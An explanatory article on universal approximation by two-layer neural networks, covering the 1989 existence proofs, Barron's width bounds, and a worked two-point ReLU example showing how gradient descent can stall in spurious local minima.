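# Universal approximation by two-layer neural networks, and whether gradient training finds the good solutions

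## Two-layer networks and the three sources of error

A two-layer neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into one output number through a single intermediate layer of simple units, the neurons. For an input x with d coordinates it has the form

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Neuron j takes the weighted sum wⱼ·x of the inputs, adds a constant bⱼ (the bias) and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function. The network then adds up the neurons' outputs, each multiplied by its output weight aⱼ. The number of neurons, m, is the width. The neurons form the hidden layer, and papers also call such a network one-hidden-layer, shallow or depth-2. It has m(d + 2) adjustable numbers, and "the weights" usually means all of them.

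A standard choice of σ is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), σ(z) = max(0, z). With one input, the graph of a ReLU neuron is a line with a single bend, flat on one side and sloping on the other, and a sum of m such neurons gives a broken line with at most m bends. In higher dimensions, the bend becomes the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, and the neuron outputs zero (is "off") on one side of it.

Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, defines a universal approximator as a family of functions that contains, for every continuous function g on a closed, bounded region and every tolerance ε > 0, some f satisfying |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε at every point x of the region. Theorems going back to George Cybenko and others in the late 1980s show that two-layer ReLU networks of unlimited width form such a family.

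These theorems prove that suitable weights exist but give no procedure for finding them. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) wrote in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* that, because such weights exist, any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden neurons, or a target that the input does not fully determine.

### Training

Learning adjusts the weights to fit examples, which are pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct output, or label. The squared loss on one example is (f(x) − y)². Its average over the n training examples is the training loss, and its average over the distribution that the examples come from is the population loss. Some authors halve both losses, which doesn't change which weights minimize them.

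Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeats one step. It computes the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the training loss with respect to each weight, and moves every weight a little way against its slope:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights, L for the training loss and η for the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the same with the slope estimated from one example or a few. Theorists often study gradient flow instead, the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a continuous path. The random start has a job to do. Two neurons with identical starting weights have identical slopes at every step, so they would stay identical for ever and do the work of one.

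Whether this procedure can go wrong depends on the shape of the loss. A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two points on it, so its value halfway between two points is at most the average of its values at those points. If no small change lowers a convex loss, no larger change does either, so there is no bad point at which to get stuck.

The loss of a two-layer network is convex in the output weights when the hidden weights are held fixed, but it is generally not convex in all the weights together. A global minimum is a setting of the weights with the lowest possible loss. A local minimum is a setting that no sufficiently small change improves, and it is spurious if a better setting exists elsewhere. At a saddle point the slope is zero, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Wherever the loss is smooth, the gradient is zero at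 all three kinds of point, which are together called stationary or critical points. A proof that training converges to a stationary point therefore does not by itself bound the distance to the global minimum, as Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

The usual way to keep these matters apart is to split the final error into parts. The version with three parts comes from Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Write E(f) for the population loss of f. Let f* be the best predictor of any kind, f_F the best one in the chosen family (say, all two-layer networks of width m), f_n the member of the family with the lowest training loss, and f̃ the network that the training algorithm actually returns. Then

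E(f̃) − E(f*) = [E(f_F) − E(f*)] + [E(f_n) − E(f_F)] + [E(f̃) − E(f_n)].

The intermediate terms cancel, so the decomposition holds for any algorithm. The bracket with f_F and f* is the approximation error, which is small when the family contains a good network. The bracket with f_n and f_F is the estimation error, which is small when finitely many examples are enough to identify that network. The last bracket is the optimisation error, which comes from training that stops short of the lowest training loss.

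Universal approximation concerns only the approximation error. For a continuous target on a bounded region, that error shrinks to zero as the width grows. But widening the network tends to increase the estimation error, and the theorem does not bound the optimisation error.

Bottou and Bousquet introduced the optimisation error to study when it is better to stop training early and use the computing time to process more data. They analysed models with a convex loss, where a long enough run gets arbitrarily close to the minimum. For a two-layer network, by contrast, the optimisation error may remain however long the run. Many statistical analyses avoid this problem. The classical ones that Jiao and colleagues review set the optimisation error to zero and study an exact minimiser of the training loss, without specifying how to compute it.

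Jiao and colleagues define the optimisation error using the training loss, whereas Bottou and Bousquet define it using the population loss. Most theorems about training bound the training-loss version, so a separate argument is needed to extend the result to new data.

### A worked example with two data points

All of this fits into an example small enough to do by hand. The data are two points, x = +1 and x = −1, both with label 1. The network has two ReLU neurons, no biases, and output weights fixed at 1:

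f(x) = ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x).

At x = +1 only the positive weights contribute, and at x = −1 only the negative ones. The weights (1, −1) give f(+1) = f(−1) = 1, so the loss is zero and the network computes |x|. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (Lu, Karniadakis and Su, 2018) uses the identity |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) to show that width 2 is enough to represent this function. The weights (−1, 1) describe the same network with its neurons swapped and also give zero loss. Halfway between them lies (0, 0), where the output is 0 at both points and the mean squared loss is 1. A convex loss would also be zero there, so this loss is not convex. The same problem arises more generally because swapping neurons leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped weights usually makes the fit worse.

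Now start gradient descent from small positive weights, say (0.1, 0.2). Both neurons are off at x = −1, and as long as both weights stay positive the loss is

L = ½[(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 1].

The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is w₁ + w₂ − 1, which is −0.7 at the start. Both weights therefore grow by equal amounts, staying 0.1 apart, until their sum reaches 1 at (0.45, 0.55). There the slope is zero and training stops. The network outputs 1 at x = +1 and 0 at x = −1, for a loss of 0.5. This is a spurious local minimum, because any small change leaves both weights positive and the output at x = −1 stuck at zero. Training from two small negative weights ends at the mirror-image minimum.

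The outcome is different when the two weights start with opposite signs. For w₁ > 0 > w₂, the loss is ½[(w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ + 1)²], a convex quadratic with its minimum at (1, −1), and gradient descent converges to that minimum.

The spurious minimum has an odd shape. Every point with w₁ + w₂ = 1 and both weights positive has loss exactly 0.5, so the minimum is a flat-floored trough and not a pit. One could slide along the floor to (1, 0) at no cost and from there go downhill to (1, −1). Gradient descent never makes the trip, since the floor has no slope along its length. The end of the floor, (1, 0), resembles a saddle: any change in w₁ raises the loss and pushing w₂ below zero lowers it. (The loss has a kink there, so it is not a saddle in the textbook sense.)

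The size of the starting weights matters too. If both are positive but differ by more than 1, as in (3, 0.5), then under gradient flow the smaller one crosses zero before their sum falls to 1, and training still ends at zero loss. The ReLU's slope is undefined at 0, and the standard software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow set it to 0 by convention, as *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) documents. Weights that start at exactly (0, 0) therefore never move, although the loss there is higher than at any nearby point.

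People commonly draw starting weights from a distribution symmetric about zero, so two weights have the same sign half the time. At width 2, training from small random weights therefore fails on half of all runs, even though the network can solve the problem exactly.

Now let the width be m. The output at +1 is the sum of the positive weights, and the output at −1 is the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights. If the starting weights and the steps are small enough, each sum rises to 1 as long as it includes at least one neuron. Training fails only if all the weights start with the same sign, which leaves every neuron off at one of the two inputs. All m neurons are off at a given input with probability (1/2)ᵐ, the same probability that Lu and colleagues prove for a single ReLU layer. They cannot all be off at both inputs, so the probability of failure is 2 × (1/2)ᵐ = 2^(1−m), which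 is 25% at width 3, about 6% at width 5 and about 0.2% at width 10.

Width 2 is enough to represent the target function, but training fails half the time. The extra neurons at width 10 aren't needed to represent the function, but with them training nearly always succeeds. Adding layers at width 2 doesn't help in the same way. When Lu and colleagues trained ten-layer networks of width 2 on |x|, about 90% of them collapsed to a constant.

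The example also shows why the three errors need separating, because each can produce the same bad network. Suppose that +1 and −1 are equally likely inputs, both always with label 1. With a single neuron, the best available weight is 1 or −1 and the population loss is 0.5, all of which is approximation error. With two neurons and a training sample that happens to contain only x = +1, the weights (0.5, 0.5) have zero training loss and a population loss of 0.5, which is estimation error. With two neurons and both points in the sample, the same weights are the spurious minimum, and the loss of 0.5 is optimisation error. The final loss alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, but they need different remedies, since more data would fix the second and not the third.

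### Teachers and students

To study optimisation error on its own, theorists often use problems whose approximation error is zero by construction. In the teacher–student setting, a fixed network (the teacher) produces the labels, and training adjusts the weights of another network (the student) to match it. If the student has the same form as the teacher and is at least as wide, some setting of its weights reproduces the teacher exactly. A problem like this, in which some network of the trained size fits the data with zero loss, is called realisable. A local minimum of a realisable problem is spurious exactly when its loss is above zero. *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) relies on this test. Many of these analyses also remove the estimation error by replacing the finite sample with the whole distribution, usually one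 whose inputs have independent standard normal coordinates ("Gaussian inputs").

The two-point example is a teacher–student problem whose teacher is |x|, so even realisable problems can have spurious minima. Safran and Shamir (2017) showed the same for Gaussian inputs in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*.

They are not inevitable either. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, studied a teacher and student that both have the form ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x). For Gaussian inputs and an angle of at most 90 degrees between the teacher's two weight vectors, they proved that every stationary point with both student weights nonzero is a global minimum or a saddle. From small starting weights, the two student neurons first align with the direction halfway between the teacher's two weight vectors, near a saddle. For typical starts they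 then separate, and each converges to a different teacher neuron. The theorem does not cover the teacher |x|, whose weights of +1 and −1 are 180 degrees apart. A neuron with one input also cannot turn gradually, because its direction is just the sign of its weight.

A student is over-parameterised if it is wider than it needs to be, which can mean wider than the target requires or wide enough to fit every training example. In the two-point example, widths above 2 are over-parameterised relative to the target, and the failure rate falls towards zero as width grows. Extra width does not have this effect for all targets and data. Zimmermann and colleagues constructed a teacher with three neurons and two inputs for which a spurious minimum exists at every student width of three or more. Their construction does not show how often training reaches that minimum. *Early alignment in two-layer networks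 training is a two-edged sword* (2024) gives a data set of three points on which gradient flow from small weights converges to the best straight-line fit, a spurious stationary point, even with infinitely many neurons.

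## Proofs that a good network exists

Three papers in 1989 proved that two-layer networks are universal approximators, each by a different method. Textbooks such as *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) still present the version in Cybenko's *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989) as the foundational one. It applies to sigmoidal activation functions, for which σ(t) tends to 1 as t → ∞ and to 0 as t → −∞. The usual example is the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The inputs come from the unit cube [0, 1]ᵈ, where each of the d coordinates lies between 0 and 1.

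The theorem is as follows. Let σ be any continuous sigmoidal function. For every continuous function g on the unit cube and every ε > 0, there are a width m and weights aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ such that

|a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ) − g(x)| < ε for every x in the cube.

The width may depend on both g and ε, so no single width works for all targets. Rescaling and shifting the inputs extends the result to other closed, bounded regions. The ReLU is not sigmoidal because it grows without limit, but the difference ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is sigmoidal, since it climbs from 0 to 1 between t = 0 and t = 1 and then stays at 1. Two ReLU neurons can therefore replace one sigmoidal neuron, so the theorem also holds for ReLU networks at twice the width.

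### Cybenko's proof by contradiction

The networks with activation σ, of every width, form a set S in the space of continuous functions on the cube. The sum of two networks is a wider network, and a multiple of a network is a network, so S is a linear subspace, like a plane through the origin in ordinary space. The theorem is that S is dense, meaning that every continuous function has members of S arbitrarily close to it. Cybenko assumes that S is not dense and derives a contradiction.

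If some continuous function were a positive distance away from S, then by the Hahn–Banach theorem there would be a linear functional L (a rule that assigns a number to each function and respects sums and multiples) that is zero on every network but not on every continuous function. If S were a plane in ordinary space, L would correspond to the direction perpendicular to it.

It helps to see such a functional at work on a family that really is too small. With one input and the activation σ(t) = t, every network is a straight line. The functional

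L(h) = h(0) − 2h(½) + h(1)

is zero for every straight line, yet for h(x) = x² it equals ½. It even yields a bound. L(h) is at most four times the largest absolute value of h, so every straight line must miss x² by at least 1/8 somewhere on [0, 1], and the line x − 1/8 achieves exactly that. A single ReLU neuron that bends at ½ breaks the pattern, since L(ReLU(x − ½)) = ½. The rest of Cybenko's proof establishes that, for a sigmoidal σ, every nonzero functional runs into some neuron on which it does not vanish.

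By the Riesz representation theorem, any such L is an integral against a finite signed measure μ, a spread of positive and negative mass over the cube. In the example μ puts mass +1 at 0, −2 at ½ and +1 at 1. A single neuron is itself a network, so L vanishes on it:

∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for every w and every b.

What remains is to prove that only μ = 0 satisfies all these equations. Cybenko makes the neuron steeper and steeper by replacing w·x + b with λ(w·x + b) + c and letting λ go to infinity. The neuron's output then tends to 1 on one side of the hyperplane w·x + b = 0, to 0 on the other side, and to σ(c) on the hyperplane itself. The integral is zero at every λ, and hence also in the limit:

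μ(half-space) + σ(c)·μ(hyperplane) = 0 for every c.

As c goes to minus infinity, σ(c) goes to 0, so the half-space has zero mass. Letting c go to plus infinity then shows that the hyperplane also has zero mass.

Every half-space has zero mass under μ, but positive and negative mass can cancel within a half-space, so we still need to show that μ itself is zero. For any direction w, we can cut the cube into parallel slabs perpendicular to w. Each slab is the difference of two half-spaces, so it has zero mass. We can make the slabs thin enough that cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) are as close to constant as we like on each one, so their integrals against μ are zero. The Fourier transform of μ is therefore zero everywhere, and only the zero measure has that property. Then L is zero on every function, which contradicts the choice of L.

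Cybenko's original 1989 version of this last step had a flaw. It extended the argument from slabs to all bounded measurable functions, on the assumption that finite sums of interval indicators (functions equal to 1 on an interval and 0 elsewhere) can uniformly approximate any such function. That is false in general, but it is true for sines and cosines over a bounded range, which is all the proof needs. In a correction under the same title, Cybenko (1992) thanked Raymond T. Melton, who had pointed out an error in the proof of this lemma and supplied a proof by the same route, from half-spaces of zero mass to a zero Fourier transform. The theorem was unaffected.

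This argument shows that a network within 0.0025 of x² exists, but it doesn't give the network's width or weights, or a procedure for searching for them. The proof doesn't use the target g after the theorem is stated. It deals with the whole family S and works by ruling out a measure. The theorem can also be proved constructively, and Cybenko cites constructive demonstrations by others that were circulating at the time.

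### Two other routes from 1989

Hornik and colleagues allowed any squashing function, their name for a non-decreasing function with limits 0 and 1. This includes discontinuous functions such as the step function, which is 0 for negative inputs and 1 otherwise. Their proof starts with networks that use cosine activation. Because 2 cos u cos v = cos(u + v) + cos(u − v), the product of two such networks is another such network. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem generalises the classical result that polynomials can approximate every continuous function. It applies to any family of continuous functions that is closed under sums and products, contains a nonzero constant and, for any two points, includes a function that takes different values at them. Cosine networks meet these conditions, so they are universal. The proof then replaces each cosine with a sum of squashing neurons that follows it closely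 over the bounded range of inputs it receives.

The proofs also cover targets with jumps, but then the network is close to the right value except on a set of inputs with small probability. Cybenko proves a similar result for classification, where the target is a label that changes abruptly at a boundary. A continuous network cannot jump, so it must get some points near the boundary wrong, but their total volume can be as small as one likes.

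The same paper contains a result about finite data that is constructive. Given n distinct points with any labels at all, some network with n hidden neurons fits every one exactly, provided the squashing function reaches the values 0 and 1. The recipe has three moves:

- Choose a direction p in which no two points have the same projection p·x, and sort the points by projection.
- Give neuron k a weight and bias that make it 0 at all the points before the k-th and 1 from the k-th point on.
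- Set its output weight to the k-th label minus the label before it (for the first neuron, just the first label).

At the k-th point the first k neurons are on, and the sum of their output weights telescopes to the k-th label.

Take the four corners of a square, with label 0 if the two coordinates are equal and 1 if they differ (the XOR problem). With p = (1, 2) the projections are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the labels in that order are 0, 1, 1, 0. Writing R(t) for the ramp ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) and s for x₁ + 2x₂, the recipe gives

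f(x) = R(s) − R(s − 2),

since the other two output weights are zero. Choose p = (1, −2) instead, and with s = x₁ − 2x₂ the recipe gives f(x) = 1 − R(s + 2) + R(s). Both networks fit all four corners exactly. At the centre of the square, though, the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. An exact fit brings the training loss to zero without any gradient descent, but it leaves the estimation error where it was, because the direction p was arbitrary. It also costs one neuron per example. Finding the best weights for a narrower network is a different matter, and in the worst case a computationally intractable one.

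Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, proved the theorem for continuous, bounded, increasing activations on any closed, bounded set. This proof comes much closer to producing a network. It starts from a formula of Irie and Miyake that expresses the target as an integral over all possible hidden weights and biases, in effect a network with a continuum of neurons. The output weight of the neuron with hidden weights w is the target's Fourier transform at w, times a known factor.

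The formula needs an activation with a finite area under its curve, which a sigmoid does not have, so Funahashi uses a bump made by subtracting one shifted sigmoid from another. Funahashi then smooths the target so that its Fourier transform decays quickly, cuts the integral down to a finite range, and replaces it with a sum over a grid, using two neurons for each grid point.

A computer could carry out this construction given the target's Fourier transform, but computing the transform requires knowing the target everywhere, and in training we have only examples. The grid also has d + 1 axes, one for each of a neuron's d input weights and one for its bias, so N points per axis require 2Nᵈ⁺¹ neurons. With ten inputs and ten points per axis, that is 200 billion neurons.

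### Exactly which activations work

Two years later, Hornik (1991) showed in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* that the activation need not be sigmoid-shaped, as long as it is continuous, bounded and not constant. The proof follows Cybenko's and changes only the final step, which shows that μ is zero. The ReLU is unbounded, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but it does cover ReLU networks because the difference of two ReLUs can form a bounded ramp. Hornik left open whether continuity was necessary.

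Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* which activations give universal approximation. Suppose σ is bounded on every bounded interval and the closure of its set of discontinuities has zero length. Then two-layer networks with activation σ are universal approximators if and only if σ is not equal to a polynomial almost everywhere. The ReLU qualifies because it is zero on a half-line but not everywhere, and a polynomial that is zero on a half-line is zero everywhere.

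One half of the proof is short. If σ is a polynomial of degree k, each neuron computes a polynomial of degree at most k in the inputs, and so does a network of any width. For example, with σ(t) = t², a million neurons approximate x³ no better than a handful do.

For the other half, Leshno and colleagues first reduce the problem to a single input. Sums of ridge functions, which depend on x only through its projection on one direction, can approximate any continuous function of several inputs. It is then enough to approximate each ridge function, a matter of one variable. Now suppose σ is smooth. The expression

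[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h

is a network with two neurons, and as h shrinks it approaches xσ′(wx + b), the derivative with respect to w. Taking k derivatives and setting w = 0 gives xᵏ times the k-th derivative of σ at b. Because σ is not a polynomial, there is a b at which that number is not zero. So networks come arbitrarily close to every power of x, hence to every polynomial, hence to every continuous function. An activation with kinks or jumps needs one more idea: averaging σ over small shifts gives a smooth function that is still a limit of networks, and if every such average were a polynomial, σ would be one too.

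The derivative trick does name weights, and the exponential activation makes them easy to see. The network

100e^(0.1x) − 200 + 100e^(−0.1x)

has three neurons (the constant is a neuron with hidden weight 0) and stays within 0.00084 of x² on [0, 1]. It works by taking a tiny difference between large numbers. Replacing 0.1 by 0.01 makes the approximation about a hundred times better and the output weights a hundred times larger.

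The theorem also depends on the biases, which Leshno and colleagues call thresholds. Without biases, a network with activation sin t can represent only odd functions, those with f(−x) = −f(x), so it cannot closely approximate cos x on [−1, 1] with any number of neurons. A bias-free ReLU network with one input computes a straight line through the origin for x ≥ 0. The bias-free network in the two-point example can therefore represent |x| exactly, but it cannot closely approximate x² on [0, 1] at any width.

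### Ten ReLUs for x²

With biases and one input, a construction by hand is easy. Mark the points of the curve y = x² at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 and join neighbours by straight segments. The slopes of the ten segments are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, …, 1.9. A ReLU neuron with hidden weight 1 and bias −k/10 switches on at x = k/10 and from there on adds its output weight to the slope. So the broken line is

f(x) = 0.1·ReLU(x) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.1) + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + … + 0.2·ReLU(x − 0.9).

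All ten hidden weights are 1, the biases run from 0 to −0.9, and the output weights are 0.1 once and 0.2 nine times. On the segment from p to p + 0.1, the line lies above the curve by exactly (x − p)(p + 0.1 − x). This gap is largest at the midpoint, where it is 0.05² = 0.0025, which is also the maximum error on the whole interval. With m neurons the maximum error is 1/(4m²), so a hundred neurons reduce it to 0.000025.

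The recipe works for any continuous g on an interval if the breakpoints are close enough together. Each output weight is the change in slope at its breakpoint, and a constant neuron supplies g(0) if it is not zero. This proves universal approximation for one input without functional analysis, and it gives the weights explicitly. Telgarsky gives the counterpart for step activations, where a staircase with ρ/ε steps (rounded up) has error at most ε when g never changes faster than ρ per unit of x. For x² and an error of 0.0025, that guarantee gives 800 neurons, while ten ReLUs are enough.

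Training is also easy here if the breakpoints are fixed in advance. It then fits only the output weights, the loss is convex in them, and gradient descent finds the minimum. The problem becomes non-convex when training must also place the breakpoints. Moving them can improve the approximation. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) notes that, for one input, ReLU networks have essentially the same approximation power as broken lines with freely placed breakpoints and a comparable number of parameters.

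### Why the construction does not carry over to many inputs

The same method works for some functions of several inputs. The identity x₁x₂ = ½[(x₁ + x₂)² − x₁² − x₂²] writes a product as a combination of three squares, each a ridge function. Twenty ReLUs for the first square, whose input ranges over [0, 2], and ten for each of the others reproduce x₁x₂ on the unit square to within 0.0025. A general target has no such formula, so the natural plan is to cut the cube into small cells and set the value in each one separately.

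With one input, that plan works because ReLUs can make a local bump. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) + 2·ReLU(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, and the three neurons cancel outside [0, 1]. With two or more inputs, no two-layer ReLU network can make a local bump. Each neuron bends along an entire hyperplane, which extends to infinity. If the network is zero outside some bounded region, it has no bend far out along each hyperplane, so the bends of the neurons that share that hyperplane must cancel there. Their combined bend has the same size all along the hyperplane, so they cancel everywhere on it. A network with no bends is affine, and an affine function that is zero outside a bounded region is zero everywhere.

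Telgarsky avoids this obstacle by adding a second hidden layer. Four ReLUs per coordinate make a trapezoid that equals 1 over one side of a small box. Adding the d trapezoids, subtracting d − 1 and applying another ReLU gives a bump that equals 1 on the box and 0 a little way outside it. The network needs about 1/δᵈ boxes of side δ, and the proof controls the average error, not the maximum. The one-input and several-input cases also differ in the same way for exact representation. *ReLU Deep Neural Networks and Linear Finite Elements* (2018) shows that ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise-linear function of d inputs with at most log₂(d + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, which is one for one input and two for two or three inputs.

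A network with a single hidden layer has to build a bump over a small box from many ridges at many angles that nearly cancel elsewhere in the region. Such constructions exist, but their size also grows exponentially with the number of inputs. *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer* (2024) gives an explicit method for setting the weights of a two-layer network, using a piecewise-linear approximation with Mᵈ pieces, where M is the number of pieces per axis and d is the number of inputs. With ten pieces per axis, one input needs ten pieces and ten inputs need ten billion. Another approach avoids the grid by adding neurons one at a time, choosing each to reduce the remaining error as much as possible, but each step requires a search for the best next neuron. *Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the version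 by Andrew Barron and co-workers carries out this search only approximately, without a guarantee of convergence. Barron's theorem on the number of neurons avoids the exponential growth, but only for target functions whose Fourier transform satisfies a special condition.

### Caveats in the original papers

Cybenko's theorem assumes no limit on the number of nodes or the size of the weights, and Cybenko wrote that the paper had "focused only on existence". Cybenko left open how many neurons are needed, but strongly suspected that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues also left open how fast the width must grow with the accuracy and the number of inputs. Leshno and colleagues wrote that their paper "does not concern learning". Current teaching texts, including *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *DL101 The Representation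 Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026), repeat these caveats.

Funahashi calls the paper's main result an existence theorem, but then takes it to suggest that the brain contains "gnostic cells", each corresponding to one recognised category. The theorem cannot support that, because it only shows that suitable weights exist.

Hornik and colleagues list "inadequate learning" among the possible causes of failure, and the term covers both estimation error and optimisation error. The two-neuron network from the two-point example, for instance, saw only x = +1 in training and got x = −1 wrong. It is wide enough and its target is deterministic, so its failure counts as inadequate learning on their list, even though the training algorithm did all that the data allowed.

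### Were the successes flukes?

As reports of successful networks multiplied in the late 1980s, Hornik and colleagues also asked whether these successes reflected some deep capability or only selective reporting and a lucky choice of problems. They concluded that the successes reflected universal approximation and were "not just flukes".

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the simple perceptron, a network with no hidden layer, can represent only a narrow class of functions. If networks with a hidden layer were similarly limited, they would have succeeded only on problems that happened to fall within their class. The universal approximation theorem rules out such a limit. However, as Hutter notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, representation is necessary but not sufficient for learnability.

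The universal approximation theorem does much less to explain why the networks succeeded. It covers networks of every width, while each trained network had one fixed width. A network of ten ReLUs with one input has at most ten bends, so it cannot follow a wave with a hundred peaks. When a network of modest size did well, its target must have been one that a modest network could approximate, and the theorem does not predict that property of the target.

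Universality is also too common to explain much, since polynomials and networks with cosine or exponential activations have it. Leshno and colleagues point out that there is even a continuous activation σ for which a single neuron, cσ(wx + b), can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function of one variable on any interval. One can build such a σ by placing scaled copies of countably many functions, which together approximate all the others, end to end along the number line. The bias then selects which function the neuron reproduces. Gradient descent on that bias would be hopeless in general, because the slope of the loss at one point on the line gives no information about which functions lie far away. Hutter calls a similar one-neuron network, which can fit any data set, a "useless" interpolator. Hornik warned in 1991 that universal activations do not all perform equally well in learning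 problems.

Hornik and colleagues proved that two-layer networks with step activations are universal approximators, just as logistic networks are. But a step is flat on both sides of its jump, so a small change in a hidden weight almost never changes the output on any training example. The slope of the loss with respect to every hidden weight is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent leaves the hidden weights unchanged. Cybenko remarked in 1989 that people used discontinuous activations less often because good training algorithms for them were lacking.

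## How many neurons and how large the weights must be

The grid constructions for several inputs use a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a class of targets for which two-layer networks avoid that growth. Whether a target f belongs to the class depends on its Fourier transform, which describes f as a mixture of waves. The wave with frequency vector ω oscillates along the direction of ω, faster the longer ω is, and the size of f̂(ω) is its amplitude. Barron's constant is

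C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

the total amplitude of all the waves, each weighted by its frequency. C is large when f contains a lot of rapid oscillation. Later authors call functions with finite C Barron functions, and many extend the name to every function that an infinitely wide ReLU network with finite total weight can represent.

Take any sigmoidal activation and any probability distribution of inputs on a ball of radius r around the origin. Barron proved that for every width m some two-layer network with m neurons has average squared error at most

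(2rC)² / m.

The dimension d does not appear in the bound. If rC = 1, then 400 neurons give an error of at most 4/400 = 0.01 for any d. (A note that Barron added in proof replaces 2rC by rC, which reduces the 400 to 100.) A ReLU network again needs twice the width for the same error. The bound is weaker than Cybenko's guarantee in one respect, because it limits the average error and not the error at the worst point. But the input distribution can be the training set itself, so if the labels are the values of f, some network with 400 neurons has a training loss of at most 0.01 on any number of examples.

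### The sampling proof

The function f(x) = x on [0, 1] illustrates the proof. A step with threshold t jumps from 0 to 1 at t. A fraction x of the thresholds in [0, 1] lie below x, so f is the average of these steps over all t in [0, 1]. If we draw m thresholds uniformly at random and average their steps, we get a network with m step neurons, each with output weight 1/m. Its value at x is the fraction of drawn thresholds below x, which has mean x and variance x(1 − x)/m. The expected squared error, averaged over x, is therefore 1/(6m). At least one draw must have no more than the expected error, so a network with squared error at most 1/(6m) exists.

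Barron does the same for a general target. The difference f(x) − f(0) is an average of cosine waves, where a wave with frequency ω has probability proportional to |ω||f̂(ω)|. Along its own direction, each wave is a mixture of steps, just as x was. After rescaling, f(x) − f(0) is an average of steps of height at most 2rC. Averaging m independent draws divides the variance of one draw by m in any number of dimensions, so the variance is at most (2rC)²/m. Steep sigmoids then approximate the steps. Barron attributes the sampling lemma to Bernard Maurey.

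With one input, random placement uses more neurons than necessary. Evenly spaced thresholds approximate x with error 1/(12m²), and Barron notes that the 1/m² rate holds for the whole class when d = 1. Careful placement gains much less in higher dimensions, because for d > 1 no sigmoidal network can achieve a worst-case rate better than m^−(1+2/d), which is m^−1.1 at d = 20.

In this construction, the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 2rC. The hidden weights must grow with the number of neurons m, because the steps need steep sigmoids, but for the logistic function growth like √m ln m is enough. On a ball of radius 1, that is about 120 for 400 neurons.

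This proof draws its neurons at random from a distribution proportional to |ω||f̂(ω)|, which requires knowing the Fourier transform of the target f. Gradient descent starts from random weights whose distribution does not depend on f, so any information about f in the hidden weights must come from the gradient.

### Why the hidden weights have to adapt

Suppose instead that we choose m functions in advance, without looking at the target, and fit only the coefficients that combine them. Polynomials, splines on a fixed grid, and two-layer networks with hidden weights frozen at their random starting values all work this way. Barron proved that, for inputs spread evenly over the unit cube and any choice of the m functions, the best fit to some target in the class has a squared error of at least order m^(−2/d).

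With d = 20 the lower bound is of order m^(−0.1), so an error of 0.01 takes about 10²⁰ terms if we ignore constants. The adaptive network with 400 neurons and 20 inputs has 8,801 adjustable numbers, including an output constant. The figure of 10²⁰ is not an exact count, because the lower bound also contains a factor of (C/d)² and a small numerical factor. Whatever the values of these constants, making the lower bound a hundred times smaller takes 10²⁰ times as many terms.

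The reason is a counting argument. Take 2m mutually orthogonal cosine waves of equal size. Linear combinations of m fixed functions span at most m dimensions, so they capture on average at most half of each wave's squared size. At least one wave is therefore left with a squared error of at least half its squared size. In high dimension there are so many low-frequency waves that all 2m can be chosen from them, which allows each a large amplitude without exceeding the limit on C.

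Training only the output weights is a convex problem, but it gives the poor rate. A network gets Barron's rate only by moving its hidden weights as well. Bach (2014), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks*, makes the same comparison using two measures of the size of an infinitely wide network. The first adds up the absolute output weights and lets the weight concentrate on a few neurons. The second uses squared weights spread over a fixed distribution of neurons, which corresponds to random, frozen hidden weights. A single ReLU neuron has size at most 1 by the first measure but generally infinite size by the second.

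### When C is large

C can itself depend on d, and if it grows exponentially, so does the bound. For the Gaussian bump exp(−|x|²/2), Barron shows that C is at most √d. With 20 inputs and r = 1, the bound is then 80/m, so 8,000 neurons are enough for an error of 0.01. For a ridge function g(a·x), where a is a unit vector, C does not depend on d. Barron expects C to be exponentially large in d for most functions that depend only on the distance |x|, though the Gaussian is an exception.

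Smoothness alone doesn't help much either. If all partial derivatives of f up to order d/2 + 2 (rounded down) are continuous, which means up to order 12 when d = 20, then C is finite on every ball, but it may still be exponentially large in d.

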